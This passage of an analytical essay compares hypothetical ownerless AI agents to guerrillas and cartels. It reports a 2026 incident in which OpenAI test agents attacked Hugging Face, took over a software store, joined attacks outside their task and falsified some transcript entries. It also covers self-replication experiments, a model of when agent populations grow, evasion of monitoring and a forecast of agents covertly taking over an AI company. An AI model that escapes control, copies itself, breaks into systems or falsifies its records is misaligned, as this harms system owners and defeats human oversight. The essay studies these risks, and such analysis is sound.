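These agents had an owner, OpenAI, which had built them, supplied every new agent that joined them and paid for the machines they ran on. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut them down in about a week. An armed group in the same position would depend on the army for its housing and food.

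### The sceptics' reply

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Stewartson, a former manager of software teams, describes the agents in the newsletter *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* (2026) as thousands of copies of one program, using brute force on a problem their owner had told them to solve. Stewartson blames the companies for negligence.

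OpenAI also plays down the incident, calling it an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model and messages from other agents. It ran the test without its normal safeguards. In later experiments, running the agents with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could reduce their tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold.

The sceptics are right about who was responsible, and the incident can be explained without human-like motives. But a computer worm can do damage in many countries without any motives. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about its products but less relevant to an ownerless agent, which would have no company to apply the safeguards.

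Newer cases suggest that the incident was not a one-off. *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026), published in a personal newsletter, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The suit alleges that agents escaped the company's control in tests more than 80 times and that the company disclosed only 27 of these escapes. Coleman adds that models from Anthropic and Google have each broken into three organizations. The agents in all of these cases had owners.

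### Money

Armed groups need money mainly to pay people. An agent needs computing power, which it could buy or steal. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, see a precedent for stealing it in criminals who secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that stole computing power this way would have no payroll and might need very little cash.

There is little public evidence on whether agents could earn enough, legally or illegally, to cover their own costs. The July incident doesn't show whether they could, because OpenAI was paying. It does give some idea of the costs. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyze the incident, mostly by having AI agents read the records.

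Computing power is also harder to loot than alluvial gold, because the most powerful chips sit in data centers whose owners measure usage and bill someone for it. Stealing it is more like tapping an oil pipeline. The theft can go on for a long time, but someone is losing money and has a reason to investigate.

### Safe havens

Computing power also takes the place of land for an agent. A guerrilla band can live in a valley that no official visits, but an agent always runs on hardware that somebody owns and can unplug. An agent doesn't need popular support, because nobody has to feed or hide it. But the owner of each machine can act against it, much as a Ugandan villager who knows where the rebels sleep can inform on them, so a large population of agents would depend on many owners not noticing or not acting.

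Bollinger and colleagues point out that the strongest models run through a small number of cloud providers, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for an escaped agent. An agent running entirely on a local machine is much harder to detect from outside, but it would probably have to use an open-weight model, which is one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For now, then, an ownerless agent would have to choose between using the strongest models and staying hidden. As open-weight models improve, staying hidden will limit its capability less.

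A company's test environment can also be a temporary haven, as OpenAI's was. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside such environments.

### Copies instead of recruits

The FARC had to find, feed and train each new fighter. A successful copy of an AI agent doesn't need to be persuaded to join, and it has all the original's abilities as soon as it starts running.

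Experiments can partly establish whether agents can copy themselves without help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a second computer and install a working AI model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Some models refused to take part, so the table gives success rates excluding and including refusals.

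| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Only the open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. In a separate demonstration, one Qwen model spread through a chain of three new machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

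The researchers deliberately made the targets easy. Each had a single known type of weakness and no defenses, and the researchers provided machines with suitable chips. An agent outside the test would have to find such machines itself and stay on them after their owners noticed it. But success rates rose steeply within a year, and more capable models have come out since.

The tests also do not show whether an agent would try to copy itself without being told to. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study from Fudan University in Shanghai in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which come close to asking for copies but do not do so directly.

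The board grew in July because OpenAI kept launching new agents and some of them found it, so no agent needed to copy itself to find recruits. But a group that depends on its opponent for recruits can lose them all at once. Activity on the board fell sharply after a large number of runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

### When would a population of agents grow?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). To do so, the agents would have to add members faster than they lost them, and Crawley and Tanaka's model (October 2026) describes when that would happen.

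Suppose $N$ agents work together on one attempt to gain computing power. The attempt succeeds with probability $p(N)$, and a success adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, a share $\mu$ of the agents disappears because they run out of computing budget or someone shuts them down. If an attempt takes time $\tau$, the population changes at the rate

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

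It grows only when $\kappa\, p(N)$ exceeds $\mu$, so the success rate has to be above $\mu/\kappa$.

If agents work separately, the success rate does not depend on how many there are. A population of incapable agents then shrinks whatever its size. Cooperation changes this, because agents can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure then falls as a power of the population:

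$$1 - p(N) = (1 - p_{\text{ref}}) \left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that a laboratory measured with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ is the gain from cooperation. Setting the success rate equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the size at which growth begins:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

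Suppose, as an invented example, that $\mu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, so the population grows only if the agents' success rate is above 0.2. A laboratory tests a small group and measures a rate of 0.05. If $\beta = 0.05$, each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 3.4%. The failure rate has to fall from 0.95 to 0.8, which takes nearly five doublings, so the threshold is $(0.95/0.8)^{20}$, or about 31 times the tested size. If the laboratory tested 16 agents, it would see a population that was bound to shrink, even though a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

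The equation for Mexican cartels also has a tipping point, but it comes from the limit on arrests. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the share lost stays the same, and larger groups grow because they succeed more often.

The threshold is very sensitive to $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.025 raises the threshold in the example from 31 to about 970 times the tested size. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for the task of gaining computing power. OpenAI has published results on security tasks only for teams of up to 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a way of thinking about the problem, and they don't know whether any existing population is near a threshold.

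The model's most doubtful assumption is that the loss rate stays constant. Larger groups attract more attention, and in July the agents' own heavy traffic crashed the software store and set off an alarm. If losses in the example doubled to 0.2 as the population grew, the agents would need a success rate of 0.4, and the threshold would rise to nearly 10,000 times the tested size. If losses reached 0.5, no population would be large enough. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that the loss rate could vary with size. It could also fall if large groups were better at avoiding detection. Easy targets would also eventually run out, which would lower $\kappa$.

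### Weak enforcement

Police arrest gang members one at a time, and no government could shut down the FARC all at once, but the owner of a computer system can shut down thousands of agents together. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

This advantage depends on one owner controlling all the machines. Air and colleagues note that stopping a self-spreading agent would mean disabling every copy, and the copies could be in many countries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar problem with ordinary business agents. When agents from many organizations interact on public infrastructure, no central authority governs them, and nobody is responsible for managing some of the risks.

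Punishment may not work either. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. Britain could offer pirates a choice between a pardon and hanging, but it is not obvious what similar choice a government could offer an agent. The July agents, however, responded to an expected penalty. They already had a way to produce the right answers but held back from simply submitting them, wrongly assuming that the scorer would disqualify them. Agents that pursue a score can respond to incentives, at least while somebody controls the score.

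RAND tested how officials might handle a much worse case in four exercises that began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

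The players first struggled to decide whom to blame. They wanted to prepare for war if China had launched the attack, but needed China's immediate help to secure networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. They also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, and wanted backups for essential services and a prearranged channel to Beijing.

The exercises cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. Attribution does seem to be a real problem, though, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

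### Corruptible insiders

Traffickers bribe officials to get the kind of inside access that many AI agents already have through passwords and permissions granted by the organizations that use them. Bollinger and colleagues call this danger institutional compromise, in which an agent with a legitimate job goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider it more urgent than escape because it requires no new capabilities. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

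That was an accident, and far from state capture. The agent had no continuing aim and gained nothing. The behavior of the people around it is a closer parallel. Bollinger and colleagues found that staff check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This can happen without bribery, so the usual signs of corruption would be missing.

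Agents can also influence each other. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI. OpenAI says its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, but the agents in those runs were not trying to persuade the reviewer.

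In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, predicted in August that within six months agents would probably be capable of running a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and slowly gain control of its work. Readers questioned how this would lead to a wider takeover, and one took the six-month forecast to cover only the first step, setting up the hidden operation. That step is plausible after the events of July. The later steps require the company to keep missing the operation as it grows, and losing control of its own models would harm the company far more than tolerating smugglers harmed most governments.

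### Late recognition

OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the board again, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software store, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the board's significance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It realized only on 20 July, ten weeks after the first note, that its agents were probably the attackers.

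As with the Mafia and the PCC, a lack of information was not the main problem. OpenAI's staff may have had good reason to treat the early signs as minor, because most warning signs are false alarms when escalation is rare. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI incidents up to mid-2026 did fairly modest damage and mostly hurt the people or organizations that caused them. This fits the nuisance stage, but it would also fit a problem that never gets worse. Nobody can calculate a base rate for ownerless agents because there are no confirmed cases.

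Investigators of AI agents have a great advantage over people who study guerrillas, because they can often read what the agents wrote to one another and much of the reasoning behind it. These records are not always reliable. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsifications were small in scale.

There is also much less time to respond. The FARC stayed small for its first 18 years. The July agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.
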